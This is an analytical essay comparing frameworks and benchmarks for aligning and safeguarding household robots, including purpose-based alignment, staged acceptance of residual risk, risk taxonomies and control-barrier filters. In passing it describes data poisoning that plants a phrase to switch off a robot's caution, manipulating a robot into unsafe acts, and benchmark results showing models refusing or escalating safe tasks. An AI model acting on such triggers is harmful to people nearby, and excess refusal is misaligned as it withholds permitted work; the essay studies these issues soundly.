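CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* covers October 2023 to March 2025. By then the partners had started real-world tests, including tests of purpose-driven behaviour, but they were still developing the scenarios and refining their measures of success. The report gives no success rates. Its "results" include a ready-to-use solution, demonstrators in the three fields and agreements with ten business partners. Its long-term impacts include a 20% gain in savings or productivity and 20 products with early adopters. These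 look like targets rather than measured or completed outcomes.

Duro has since presented advances in all three fields at the 2026 European Robotics Forum, according to *Richard Duro calls for more autonomous safe and explainable robotics* from CITIC, his research centre at the University of A Coruña. CORDIS also lists a final report on methods for accomplishing purposes in "many realistic situations", and another on initial algorithms for grounding purposes through visual examples. The project ended two months ago, so more results may appear.

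The most useful test of the framework would be a comparison in one of these settings. Researchers could have two identical robots work in the same shop, one with a purpose and one without, and count the useful skills each learned and the forbidden things each did. A demonstration of one robot sorting fruit wouldn't show what the purpose had contributed.

### From "desires" to "robot purposes"

The framework's term "desire" also became "robot purpose" between March 2024 and April 2025. The new term makes the parallel with human purposes obvious, and it doesn't suggest that the robot wants anything.

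The change was incomplete. In the conclusion of the April 2025 version, Baldassarre and colleagues still call needs and missions "desires". They also list five challenges, including attention and teams of robots, although they divide the problem into four different sub-problems in the main text. They use "autonomy-alignment problem" in the title but introduce "alignment-autonomy problem" as a new term in the introduction, and use both from then on.

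Most of this looks like text left over from earlier drafts, and few readers will be misled by two words in a different order. The paper's use of "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" in two different senses is more troublesome. In one part, an extrinsic purpose is to change the robot's surroundings or keep the robot working, while an intrinsic purpose is to gain knowledge. A few pages later, the problem is extrinsic if the user is satisfied with one good outcome, and intrinsic if she wants the robot to master all of them. A user who wants every possible arrangement of sorted fruit therefore has an extrinsic purpose in the first sense and an intrinsic one in the second.

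One change of notation in the 2025 version fixed a formula. P now stands for the purpose itself instead of the whole encoding space, so the conditions for competence exclude descriptions that don't fit the purpose. The problem with noisy sensors remains.

Six researchers who work closely together couldn't keep their terms consistent through one paper, so a whole field will probably find it harder. But revising drafts is normal, and these revisions don't show that the attempt is hopeless. The distinctions changed little between versions. Both separate what a person wants from what the robot represents, and a purpose that applies anywhere from a goal in one place. The term "robot purpose" has lasted at least a year, since Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues, two of whom helped write the framework, were using it in 2026.

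### Who uses the framework's terms

Even within the project, researchers use the vocabulary selectively. Cartoni and colleagues cite the framework and adopt "purpose", but they don't divide robot purposes into needs and missions. The short H-GRAIL paper doesn't cite the framework, although all four of its authors also wrote the framework. Its term "goal" corresponds to the framework's "state-goal".

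Van Lier and colleagues, including Duro and Santucci, did their work on acceptable misalignment within PILLAR-Robots. They cite H-GRAIL and the paper by Morelli and colleagues, but they don't cite the framework or use the terms "triangular alignment" and "state-goals". They do use "mission", for the common aim of people who work in an organisation such as a museum or a hospital. This may reflect a different subject, since they discuss how society should introduce robots, not how a robot should represent a purpose. Still, Duro and Santucci, who also co-authored the framework, evidently didn't need its terms to write about aligning the same kind of robot.

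The project has tried to interest other researchers. CITIC (2025) announced a workshop in Prague on "Alignment through Purpose in Autonomous Robots", held at a conference on development and learning. Three of the four invited speakers were Duro, Santucci and Baldassarre, so the programme is weak evidence of interest elsewhere.

No independent group appears to have built a robot on the framework or adopted its definitions. The framework is less than three years old, so this isn't strong evidence against it. But it means that nobody independent has checked whether two teams using the definitions would classify the same robot in the same way, as they should with a common vocabulary.

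### Starting with the hardest robots

Baldassarre and colleagues give two reasons for starting with open-ended learning robots. They consider these robots an important class in themselves, and they argue that they are probably the hardest to align, because designers give them intrinsic motivations so that they will explore without human guidance. Whatever keeps these robots aligned should therefore provide a foundation for aligning less independent ones.

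One objection to the purpose framework is that most robots in use have set tasks. For example, people had already chosen the purpose of the humanoid that sorted brackets for Mercedes-Benz and decided which arrangement of brackets would satisfy it. Because the robot had only one job, it had little need to arbitrate between purposes. The main remaining problem was competence, which roboticists were studying long before anyone proposed a purpose framework.

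Solving a hard case also helps with easier ones only if the hard case includes their problems. Open-ended learners have unusual freedom over their goals, but a robot with a fixed goal can still put plastic on a hot stove, obey a disguised request for something dangerous, or ignore a lodger whose wishes its owner never mentioned. Solving the problem of self-chosen goals would leave all of these problems unsolved. The experiments so far have also placed open-ended learners, supposedly the hardest case, in rather easy surroundings. On a table with three buttons and a cylinder, a robot can do little that a person could object to.

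The framework covers only end states, partly because these are the most common kind of objective. Starting with the most common kind is reasonable, but the same reasoning would favour starting with robots that have set tasks.

Their choice looks better for robots between these extremes. "Tidy the kitchen" is a set task, but a robot has to work out what it means in a kitchen its manufacturer never saw, which is the grounding problem. Van Lier and colleagues add that robots built for general use are harder to anticipate, because they may learn in many places and for people with different aims. The robot that practised with blue cubes is a simple example of a robot between the extremes, because a person limited what it should learn about and it chose the rest.

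The work on alignment and grounding could be useful for household robots fairly soon. The parts about robots that generate their own purposes will matter only if manufacturers let their products keep learning after they sell them. A company that has to pay for damage its robots cause may prefer to stop their learning before sale.

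## What do rival frameworks propose?

Van Lier and colleagues would let a robot keep learning after its sale, but only within limits that people had already tried out in an organisation such as a hospital. Two schemes published in 2026 overlap with theirs. Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose robots into types, and Feng and colleagues treat value alignment as the latest addition to robot safety. All three groups deal with robots that might do something people don't want, but they disagree about which of these failures are alignment failures.

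### Is full alignment impossible?

The designer of an open-ended learner doesn't know what it will learn, where people will use it or how its presence will change those places. Simulated scenarios help only a little, because nobody knows how likely each one is. Giving the robot human values seems to address this problem, since a robot with the right values should behave acceptably even in situations that nobody foresaw.

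Van Lier and colleagues argue that this can never fully work. They draw four challenges from Gabriel and from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*:

- Authority selection: who may choose the values, when not everyone can take part?
- Value selection: a short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, but a long one may contain conflicts.
- Genuine value change: people's values change over time.
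- Technical realisation: can anyone teach or encode values with all their background assumptions and exceptions?

A nursing home that buys a care robot would face all four problems. The manager might choose the robot's values without consulting residents who have dementia. Keeping residents safe conflicts with respecting their wishes when an unsteady resident wants to walk to the garden alone. In ten years, residents may feel differently about cameras. The robot also has to learn to knock before entering a room, except when somebody inside has fallen.

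Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible in theory as well as in practice. Their practical argument is convincing for robots that learn without a fixed list of tasks, but their theoretical argument has a gap.

If full alignment means satisfying everybody's values, disagreement rules it out. When a resident's daughter wants the robot to film him at night and he doesn't, nothing the robot does will suit both. To handle such disagreements, Gabriel looks instead for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards that suit the systems' social role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated. A robot could comply perfectly with a negotiated rule about filming even if the daughter disliked it.

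Großmann (2026) objects in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that a proposal of this kind only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but defining a fair process is hard, not impossible. Nursing homes, for example, agree on house rules without a perfect theory of fairness.

The challenge of value change shows only that alignment may not last. A robot that matches its users' values today is aligned today, even if those values change next year. Großmann describes a more troubling version, "performative target shift", in which AI systems change the values by which people judge them. After a year with a care robot, a resident may care less about being filmed. The robot then looks better aligned, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

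Technical realisation is the strongest of the four. Großmann collects mathematical results about the limits of checking AI systems, including a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every sufficiently expressive system, whether its next action will cause harm. These results concern the worst case, so they rule out a general method for certifying every robot, but a robot can be aligned even if nobody can prove it. Großmann also accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. A robot that only carries water along one corridor might qualify, but an open-ended learner probably wouldn't.

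Van Lier and colleagues also deny that a more closely aligned robot is always more acceptable. Suppose care robot A does what the staff want in 99 situations out of 100, but in the other gives a resident somebody else's heart medicine. Robot B does what they want in only 90, but all ten of its mistakes are putting cups on the wrong shelf. Robot A is closer to full alignment by a simple count, but no sensible home would choose it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) addresses the same worry mathematically by deriving the conditions under which an agent with catastrophic values can slip past an imperfect alignment technique.

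Someone who wants to maximise alignment could reply that the count was a poor measure and that weighting each mistake by its harm would put B ahead. But somebody would then have to decide how much weight to give each harm and how much harm is tolerable, which is the question van Lier and colleagues think researchers should be asking.

### When is misalignment acceptable?

Van Lier and colleagues use a playground as their model. The builder can't stop children from falling, but can limit how far they fall and put something soft underneath. The risk that remains after such precautions is called the residual risk. The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to judge this risk acceptable, and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, asks organisations to compare it with a stated tolerance. Neither fully defines "acceptable". Van Lier and colleagues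 propose that a residual risk is acceptable when it is limited and justified, and when people can revise their assessment of it.

A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. Likelihood and severity matter, but so do the number of people exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible and whether small risks add up. Suppose 1,000 care robots each hand over 50 items a day and make a mistake once in 10,000 handovers. Together they would make five mistakes a day, which could be tolerable if they were spilled glasses of water but not if they were wrong doses of medicine.

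Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. Residents may accept a robot because the home offers no alternative, but that doesn't make the risk ethically acceptable. The assessment also has to stay open to revision because circumstances change. For example, playground equipment that was safe for decades now burns children in hotter summers.

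These conditions identify the issues for panels to debate, but they don't include any thresholds, so two panels could apply them to the same robot and reach opposite verdicts.

Van Lier and colleagues also propose that people do more of the anticipating, as they do with animals. Nobody knows exactly where a dog will run, but its owner knows roughly what its body allows, what it has done before and what the garden offers it. One weakness of this comparison is that dogs change slowly, whereas a software update can give a robot new abilities overnight and leave the owner's knowledge out of date.

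### A care robot in four stages

The framework has four stages. System alignment and context alignment should make the robot safe enough to use, and normative and individual alignment should make it useful. Suppose a company has built a care robot that fetches things and helps people out of chairs. It has two arms, a face and a human voice.

In system alignment, the company first matches the robot's abilities to its job, a step van Lier and colleagues call "technical alignment". The robot should be robust, so that it still delivers the water when a walking stick is on the floor. Where possible, it should also be fault tolerant, so that it still delivers it if one of its cameras fails.

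The company then matches the robot's appearance to its abilities. If the eyes are only painted on, a resident may nod at them and expect a response, so the company should remove them or put cameras behind them. A robot can also be more capable than it looks. Boston Dynamics' Atlas is shaped like a person but moves in ways that people can't, so a bystander may misjudge what it will do next. The company has to explain any mismatch it can't remove, for example with demonstrations.

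In context alignment, a group that might include nurses, regulators, social scientists and ethicists uses the company's test results to list what could go wrong in a nursing home. The group can approve the robot, reject it or ask for changes. Some changes may be to the home, such as a marked lane in the corridor or a rule against handing the robot hot drinks. Van Lier and colleagues call this "enveloping" and would allow it only if the robot is the preferred option for the job, since the changes can burden workers and residents. Otherwise, the robot goes back to its developers.

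In normative alignment, the home introduces the robot gradually, perhaps starting with daytime water deliveries on one corridor while staff watch. Suppose it learns to clear away cups as soon as residents put them down. Staff like the tidy tables, but residents keep losing their tea, so the home phases this behaviour out. By the end of the stage, the home has an "authorized envelope" of behaviours the robot may learn.

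Individual alignment takes place in private homes. A man who lives alone can now have the robot, and it is allowed to learn that he likes tea before his pills, because that falls within the envelope. If the robot malfunctions, a monitoring team can take it away and an insurance scheme can compensate him. If he misuses a robot that requires a licence, he can lose the licence, as the owner of an exotic pet might.

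The move from the nursing home to the man's flat is the weakest part of the plan. The home may have phased out singing at six in the morning because it woke the other residents, but the man has no neighbours and might enjoy it. An open-ended learner may also come up with behaviours that never appeared in the home. Somebody, or the robot itself, has to decide whether these fall within the envelope, and van Lier and colleagues don't explain how. They don't describe a trial with a real robot, or say who would oversee the stages and which laws would make companies follow them.

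### Is a working camera a form of alignment?

Van Lier and colleagues use "alignment" in two senses. They want robots to align with moral values, but by "technical alignment" they mean that a robot's abilities match its function. A camera that stops working breaks that match without conflicting with anyone's morals. They also use "technical" in two senses, because the challenge of technical realisation concerns teaching values to a machine.

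Such a broad use has precedents. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) treats competence, the knowledge and skills a model needs for its purpose, as part of aligning AI models. The broad use is also practical, because a resident knocked over by a robot doesn't care whether bad values or a bad camera caused it, and a single process makes it harder for engineers and ethicists to leave the problem to each other.

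Counting every malfunction as a misalignment incident weakens the paper's main argument. Every machine breaks down eventually, so such incidents would keep occurring, and the four challenges about values aren't needed to show that. Großmann warns that misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure if people infer it from bad outcomes, so he wants them to set the target beforehand. Technical alignment meets this requirement, since the company specifies the robot's function in advance and can check whether the robot performs it. The concept is sound, but "reliability" would be a clearer name for it.

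*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, separates an AI system's honest mistakes from misalignment because they need different remedies. Standard safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce harm from honest mistakes. Misalignment requires a separate strategy, starting with good oversight of what the system is doing. By that standard, a robot's broken camera needs repair and should not be called misalignment.

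### Hazards, misalignment and attackers

Sinha and colleagues organise risks by type, not by stage. Their third category, after contextual hazards and misalignment, is adversarial actors, who misuse or attack a robot. Misuse ranges from a curious user testing whether the robot will do something slightly unsafe to a criminal using it as a weapon. An attacker might edit a warning sign out of the robot's camera images, or plant a phrase in its training data that later switches off its caution. Intent separates this category from the others. Putting plastic on a hot stove is a contextual hazard if the robot does it by itself, but misuse if somebody tricked it into doing so.

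Some rival frameworks describe physical and semantic safety as two ends of a spectrum. Towards the semantic end, the danger depends more on context and the harm takes longer to happen. A swinging metal arm is dangerous in almost any kitchen and hurts people immediately, but a blanket on a space heater is dangerous only if the heater comes on, and the fire may start an hour later.

They take the term "semantic safety" from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), whose ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model agrees with people about which instructions are undesirable in a given situation. Sermanet and colleagues chose "desirability" because it covers preferences as well as injuries, and they acknowledge that it varies between people. They call the rate of agreement the "alignment rate", and it was 84.3% with the best set of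 written rules. So a leading test of semantic safety measures agreement with people, which is what many researchers mean by alignment.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, also tests what a model would do about a danger. It has 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 image-sequence tasks, with all images taken from AI-generated videos. For a single image, the model has to choose whether to proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In a sequence, it can also recover from a failure by itself or call a human. It then has to identify the danger and propose a workable next step.

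The best model overall, Claude Opus 5.5, chose the right response for 72.6% of the single images. It also identified the danger correctly in 69.6%, but it got everything right, including the next step, in only 56.1%. On the sequences, it got everything right in 61.5%. It never agreed to a request it should have refused, but it failed to simply proceed in 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks, so excessive caution accounts for some of its errors.

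Cui and colleagues also trained two small models on 40,000 examples. The models then scored higher overall, but they more often called a human when they could have recovered alone.

Sinha and colleagues put misalignment in its own category because it concerns whether a robot should do something, not whether it could. They call a bad plan "reasoning misalignment" and a good plan carried out badly "action misalignment". When plan and action don't match, the robot may do the right thing for the wrong reason. For example, it might keep plastic off the hot stove only because the stove is cluttered, so the problem wouldn't show until someone cleared the stove.

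The paper doesn't fully separate hazards from misalignment. It uses switching off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance as an example both of why safety depends on context and of reasoning misalignment. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the first refers to the danger and the second to the reasoning behind the action. The categories therefore describe different aspects of an event, and a single event can belong to both.

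They define the categories this way to identify technical problems for researchers to work on. They also want AI alignment researchers to start working on robots, and a category with a familiar name may help.

### Value alignment inside safety

Feng and colleagues divide robot safety into three kinds, in the order they developed. Functional safety developed around industrial robots and deals with failing components and software faults. Physical safety came with robots that work beside people, and limits how hard a robot may press or hit a person. Behavioural safety, the newest kind, deals with harm from a robot's own decisions in a world it can only partly observe.

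The core methods of behavioural safety in their scheme are value alignment, monitoring the robot as it runs, and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. A robot needs all three kinds of safety in the scheme. A kitchen robot, for example, needs a working emergency stop and a gentle touch as well as good judgement about stoves.

Feng and colleagues treat alignment as part of safety because methods for aligning chatbots mostly filter text, and an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement. They therefore want developers to check a robot's plans against people's intentions and physical limits together.

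One framework defines alignment as the fit between a robot's behaviour and human intent. It treats alignment as broader than ethics because alignment also covers whether a robot keeps to what someone intended over a long task. But it doesn't specify whose intent counts. If a burglar talks a robot into opening a window, the robot's behaviour fits his intent. The framework lists such manipulation as a typical risk to behavioural safety, so "human intent" presumably means the intent of legitimate users, but the definition doesn't include that restriction.

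Other researchers reverse the relationship between safety and alignment. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) suggests treating safety as one of the things an AI system should be aligned with. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found 32 papers that define alignment as safety constraints, which makes the two nearly the same.

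It seems more accurate to say that safety and alignment overlap. A robot that always serves tea in the cup its owner hates is misaligned but safe. If metal fatigue snaps its arm and the arm falls on her foot, the robot is unsafe, but its goals and decisions were not at fault. A robot that leaves plastic on a hot stove is both unsafe and misaligned.

### Three accidents

The table applies each scheme to three accidents. Sinha and colleagues themselves discuss the chips and the plastic, and the other entries follow from the schemes' definitions.

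| Accident | Van Lier and colleagues | Sinha and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gripper crushes a bag of chips | System alignment if it can't grip gently, or a later stage if it learned to grip hard | Action misalignment | Behavioural safety, or functional safety if a force sensor failed |
| A robot leaves plastic on a hot stove | Context alignment, if nobody checked whether the robot could cope with a stove | Semantic safety, and reasoning misalignment if it planned to use the stove | Behavioural safety |
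| A sensor fault causes a collision | System alignment | Physical safety | Functional safety for the fault, physical safety for the impact |

The schemes disagree most about the bag of chips, but this hardly affects the repair. If the gripper has no touch sensor, the hardware team has to add one. If it has one but its training rewarded only picking things up, the training has to change. The label "action misalignment" might wrongly suggest retraining in both cases, although Sinha and colleagues say elsewhere that hardware limits what software can achieve.

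Feng and colleagues also grade accidents by severity, from S1 for a data error with no physical effect to S5 for death or severe injury. Their S4 includes both minor injuries and material damage so, read literally, it gives a crushed bag of chips the same grade as a bruised resident, which they presumably did not intend.

For the plastic on the stove, the choice of scheme can change who has to act. Sinha and colleagues mostly give the work to developers, who should collect examples of failures, train the robot on them and add a monitor that stops dangerous actions. Van Lier and colleagues would also let the group that approves the robot for a nursing home require a guard around the stove, or keep the robot out of the kitchen during cooking, so the home would share the work. A manufacturer might be too willing to shift work to the home, which is a good reason for Van Lier and colleagues to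 restrict enveloping.

The label can also affect how much evidence a regulator demands. Industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508 specify how reliable a safety function must be. For functions that a machine rarely needs, even the lowest level in IEC 61508 allows at most one failure in ten. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced a successor to the ASIMOV benchmark, expresses the hope that AI systems will eventually meet such standards. If keeping plastic off stoves counted as a safety function, a model that handles 56% of EmbodiSafety's single images correctly would seem to fall far short. The comparison is rough, because EmbodiSafety contains many hazards and counts excessive caution as an error.

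Developers already distinguish a model's safety behavior from a safety guarantee. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company's robot models should stop work when a person enters their area, but warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory that needs a guarantee would have to get it from separate, certified equipment.

All three schemes make the manufacturer responsible for preventing the collision, so it makes little practical difference that van Lier and colleagues count it as misalignment. Sensor faults are harder to classify when they affect a robot's judgement. According to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* (2026), a group called Robocurve found that robots exceeded an accepted level of risk in 27% of its tests, and in 88% when researchers blurred the camera images.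 In one dangerous task, a robot put a can of flammable material on a hob. The article doesn't give results for each task, so the blur may have impaired the robots' aim more than their judgement. But a robot with a dirty lens could plausibly leave plastic on a stove because it can't see that the stove is on. Sinha and colleagues would classify that under semantic safety, although more training about stoves wouldn't help much while the lens was dirty.

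## How can approaches that use different words be compared?

If a robot leaves plastic on a stove because its lens is dirty, an engineer can clean the lens without deciding whether the incident was a semantic hazard or a case of misalignment. People with different vocabularies often cooperate well, so a single vocabulary is worth adopting only if its benefits justify the effort of agreeing on it.

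### Cooperation without agreement

Physicists who build detectors and physicists who write theories may understand a particle differently, but they still run experiments together. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compared their laboratories to trading zones, where peoples with different languages and customs exchange goods. The traders can disagree about what an object means as long as they agree on the terms of the exchange. They often develop a pidgin, a simplified language with just enough words for the trade. If the contact lasts, the pidgin can grow into a full language.

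A control engineer and the developer of a vision-language-action model (VLA) could agree on a speed limit without agreeing on a theory of safety. The engineer wants a number in metres per second because a proof depends on it, and the developer accepts the number because the robot arm then breaks fewer cups.

The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described a similar kind of cooperation in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley. Trappers, amateur naturalists and professional biologists handled the same dead animals for different reasons. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects, meaning that they are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing. The museum's standard forms, on which collectors noted where and when they had found an animal, were also boundary objects.

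Robot benchmarks work in much the same way. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Safety-CHORES, a set of simulated household tasks, to test a training method from reinforcement learning. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) used tasks from the same set to test a method that borrows from control theory.

Some disagreements about words would continue under any definition. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie described concepts such as art and democracy as essentially contested. Such a concept is a term of praise for something with many parts, and people who weigh the parts differently can each give good reasons for their own use of it. "Aligned" fits this description fairly well, since Anna and Ben could argue indefinitely about whether obedience to the owner or respect for a lodger's door matters more. It fits less well in that Gallie thought the rivals must all accept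 the authority of an original example, and there is no agreed example of an aligned robot. But if he was roughly right, a committee that defined "aligned" would be taking a side in the argument without ending it.

By contrast, people can agree on whether a robot kept to a distance of half a metre, even if they dispute whether half a metre is enough.

### Where loose meanings cause trouble

Traders and museum collectors want the exchange to work, and they can sort out misunderstandings as they go. A regulator needs words that mean the same thing to a manufacturer, an inspector and a judge, because it often deals with companies that would gain from a vague rule, and its decisions bind people who took no part in the negotiation.

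Incident reports have a similar problem. Suppose one manufacturer records every crushed bag of chips as misalignment and another records it as a gripper fault. Anyone counting misalignment incidents would conclude that the first company's robots had worse values, even if both companies' robots crushed the same number of bags. When NHTSA, the US road safety agency, ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes, it used SAE's levels of driving automation to specify which cars the order covered. Household robots have no equivalent in common use.

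Researchers also need terms with fixed meanings to build on each other's numbers. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve ways of testing the safety of robots that handle objects, including its own. It points out that LIBERO-Safety makes safety part of its definition of success, while the benchmark it builds on counts only whether the robot finished the task. A robot that scores 70% on LIBERO-Safety could easily be better than one that scores 90% on the original benchmark.

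Shared terms are mostly needed for events and measurements. A regulator can limit how fast a robot arm moves near a person without adopting a theory of alignment, and two laboratories can agree on what counts as a collision while disagreeing about human values. A common set of questions may therefore be more useful than a common vocabulary for comparing whole approaches.

### One counter, four approaches

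Suppose a robot has to clear a plastic chopping board, a mug and a frying pan from a counter. The nearest free surface is a hot stove, where the pan may go but the board may not. A person is standing 0.8 m from the robot's gripper.

Four approaches to this task come from different communities: a control barrier function, a VLA trained under safety constraints, a written set of rules and the purpose framework. They are only partly alternatives to one another, because some handle only part of the task.

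### The barrier function and the person at 0.8 metres

A control barrier function gives each state x of the robot and its surroundings a number, h(x). The number is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. If the engineer wants the gripper to stay at least 0.5 m from the person, and d is the distance between them in metres, then

h = d − 0.5.

The controller must choose movements that satisfy

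dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Here dh/dt is how fast h is changing, and α is a rate constant that sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. At 0.8 m, h is 0.3. With α at 1 per second, h may fall by no more than 0.3 per second, so the gripper and the person may approach each other at no more than 0.3 m/s. At 0.6 m the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at 0.5 m they may not get any closer.

If the robot always moved at the maximum allowed speed, the distance after t seconds would be 0.5 + 0.3e^(−t). That is about 0.61 m after one second and 0.54 m after two, and it never reaches 0.5 m. Doubling α would allow 0.6 m/s at the start and stop the robot more sharply, but the boundary would stay at 0.5 m.

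Engineers often use the inequality as a filter. Another program proposes a movement, and the filter passes it on if it satisfies the inequality or replaces it with the closest permitted movement if it doesn't. A proposed approach at 0.2 m/s goes through unchanged, and one at 0.5 m/s is reduced to 0.3 m/s.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that can easily fail in a kitchen. Closing speed includes the person's own movement, so if she steps towards the gripper at 0.8 m/s, the gripper has to retreat at 0.5 m/s or more. If the arm can't move that fast, no permitted movement exists. The camera may also place her 10 cm too far away, in which case she is really at 0.7 m and the filter should have allowed only 0.2 m/s.

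The board is a harder problem because the filter can't determine that it is plastic or that the stove is hot. Once another program supplies those facts, a second barrier function could keep the board, but not the frying pan, away from the stove.

Researchers have begun to put such limits around VLAs. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training alone leaves a robot's behaviour dependent on a model's probabilistic output, so it proposes an explicit safety layer that works while the VLA is running and needs no retraining.

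Tayal and Nambi tested VisionCBF, a related method that Tayal had helped develop and that learns from camera images. VisionCBF accumulated less safety cost than SafeVLA on each of five simulated tasks, but it had a higher success rate on only one. On the Safety-CHORES navigation task, it succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 59% for SafeVLA. Caution may explain part of this difference. These results are also limited evidence about the filter in the kitchen, where h is an exact formula and not an estimate from images.

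### A VLA with a budget for damage

SafeVLA builds safety into the model during training. Zhang and colleagues start with a VLA that has already learned household tasks from expert demonstrations. They train it further by trial and error in simulation, to

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ b.

The robot receives reward for finishing the task and cost for unsafe events, and b is the budget for that cost. To enforce the budget, the training program subtracts λ × (cost − b) from the reward. It raises the weight λ while the cost is above b and lowers it while the cost is below b, so nobody has to guess the right weight beforehand.

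The robot incurs two kinds of cost. It incurs an object cost of 1 whenever an object unrelated to the task moves or turns by more than a set amount in one time step, and a cost of 2 if two or more such objects do. It incurs a robot cost of 1 when it hits something that could damage its hardware.

In the kitchen, a robot would be penalized for knocking over a vase while reaching for the board, but not for putting the board on the stove or crowding the person. Zhang and colleagues want to protect people and say a robot should limit its speed and force around them, but neither of their penalties measures this. Developers could add a penalty that does, if they also put people in the simulated rooms.

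The published version of the paper reports that SafeVLA reduced the cumulative cost of safety violations by 83.58% compared with the state-of-the-art method, while slightly improving task success. In the first version, which gives results for each task, SafeVLA's average cost in navigation was 1.85, compared with 12.36 for FLaRe, a method that optimises only for the task. When the researchers cut the cost budget from half of FLaRe's cost to a tenth, the success rate fell only from 86.8% to 82.2%.

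The results were less stable when the surroundings looked different. When the researchers changed the colours in a find-and-fetch task, SafeVLA's average safety cost rose from about 9 to about 15. Something as minor as unusual kitchen tiles might therefore make a robot less safe. All the tests were in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues say real robots will also need external protection such as physical barriers or filters.

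Tayal and Nambi object to the trade-off between reward and cost itself. A penalty that applies everywhere can make a robot timid even when it is far from any danger. ShieldVLA instead learns to estimate the worst safety margin that lies ahead if the robot behaves as safely as it can from now on:

V(s) = max over policies of min over time of γᵗℓ(sₜ).

Here ℓ is the safety margin, which is positive in safe states, and γ gives later moments less weight. If the estimate is well above zero, the robot trains only on its task; otherwise, it trains only on getting back to safety.

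The margin comes from another AI model, which scores each camera image against a short list of questions. One list covers how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading for it or touching it, how visible it is to the camera, and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A question about meltable objects on hot surfaces would fit easily into this list, though the scoring model would still have to recognise a hot stove.

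Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's success rate was 13 percentage points higher than SafeVLA's on average over the five tasks. They put the average reduction in safety cost at 57%, but the costs in their results table give an average of about 47%, which is still a large improvement. But ShieldVLA's success rates ranged from 32% to 68%, and it too has yet to control a physical robot.

### When 86.5% becomes 59%

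Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA succeeds in 86.5% of navigation attempts, while Tayal and Nambi report 59% on what appears to be the same task.

Most of the difference probably comes from how the two papers define "success". In the first paper, the robot succeeds if it completes the task, while in the second it must also do so without any safety violations. The average costs are almost identical (1.85 and 1.82), which supports this explanation. If the two sets of runs are comparable, about 27 of every 100 attempts reached the target but did something unsafe on the way. That would be nearly a third of the attempts the first paper counts as successes.

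So Safety-CHORES served as a boundary object, but the researchers who used it defined its most important word differently. Tayal and Nambi state their definition clearly, so a careful reader can notice the difference, but someone who copied both numbers into a survey would miss it.

Fan and colleagues found the same gap on a larger scale. Their benchmark, which is unrelated to SafeVLA despite its name, adds safety checks to existing simulated tasks without changing the tasks. Of the 24 VLAs they tested, 15 finished more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of those 15 models' attempts broke at least one safety limit. In simulated kitchens, 38% to 56% of successful attempts did so, depending on the model.

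The limits cover things like contact force, spilling, dropping and nudging other objects, but not heat damage or distance to people. A robot could therefore leave the board on the stove, pass close to the person and still get a perfect safety score.

### Rules in plain English

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put at the start of an AI model's prompt. The model also receives a camera image, a description of the situation and an instruction, and judges whether the instruction violates the rules. If it does, the robot should refuse.

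Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generate such rules from realistic scenes. They begin with an ordinary picture of a home or office. One model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another edits it into the picture. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones.

The rules tend to be too narrow or too absolute, so the researchers also automated the process of revising them. A model invents a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, then amends the rule to cover it. For example, a rule that a robot may never injure a human being would prevent a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended rule allows for minimising overall harm. Such amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%.

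Rules in plain English work well for the chopping board. Sermanet and colleagues give a soft toy on a hot stove as an example of what a robot should avoid. A model that applies the reason behind this example would probably also keep plastic off the stove but still allow a frying pan, so nobody has to write a formula for things that melt.

The case of the person at 0.8 m is more difficult. One generated rule requires the robot to move "slowly and predictably" near humans, but it doesn't specify whether 0.3 m/s is slow. The instruction to clear the counter also breaks no rule. The danger arises only when the robot chooses to put the board on the stove, so the model would have to check each step of the plan, not just the original request. Even then, an arm could accidentally drop the board on the stove on the way to the cupboard.

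Most of the evidence for constitutions consists of answers to questions. ASIMOV's alignment rate, for instance, is a score on yes-or-no verdicts. Cui and colleagues argue that tests built around rule-following and binary judgements don't adequately show whether a model understands a hazard and can make a safe decision. Sermanet and colleagues say their constitutions are for research, not for uses that require safety guarantees.

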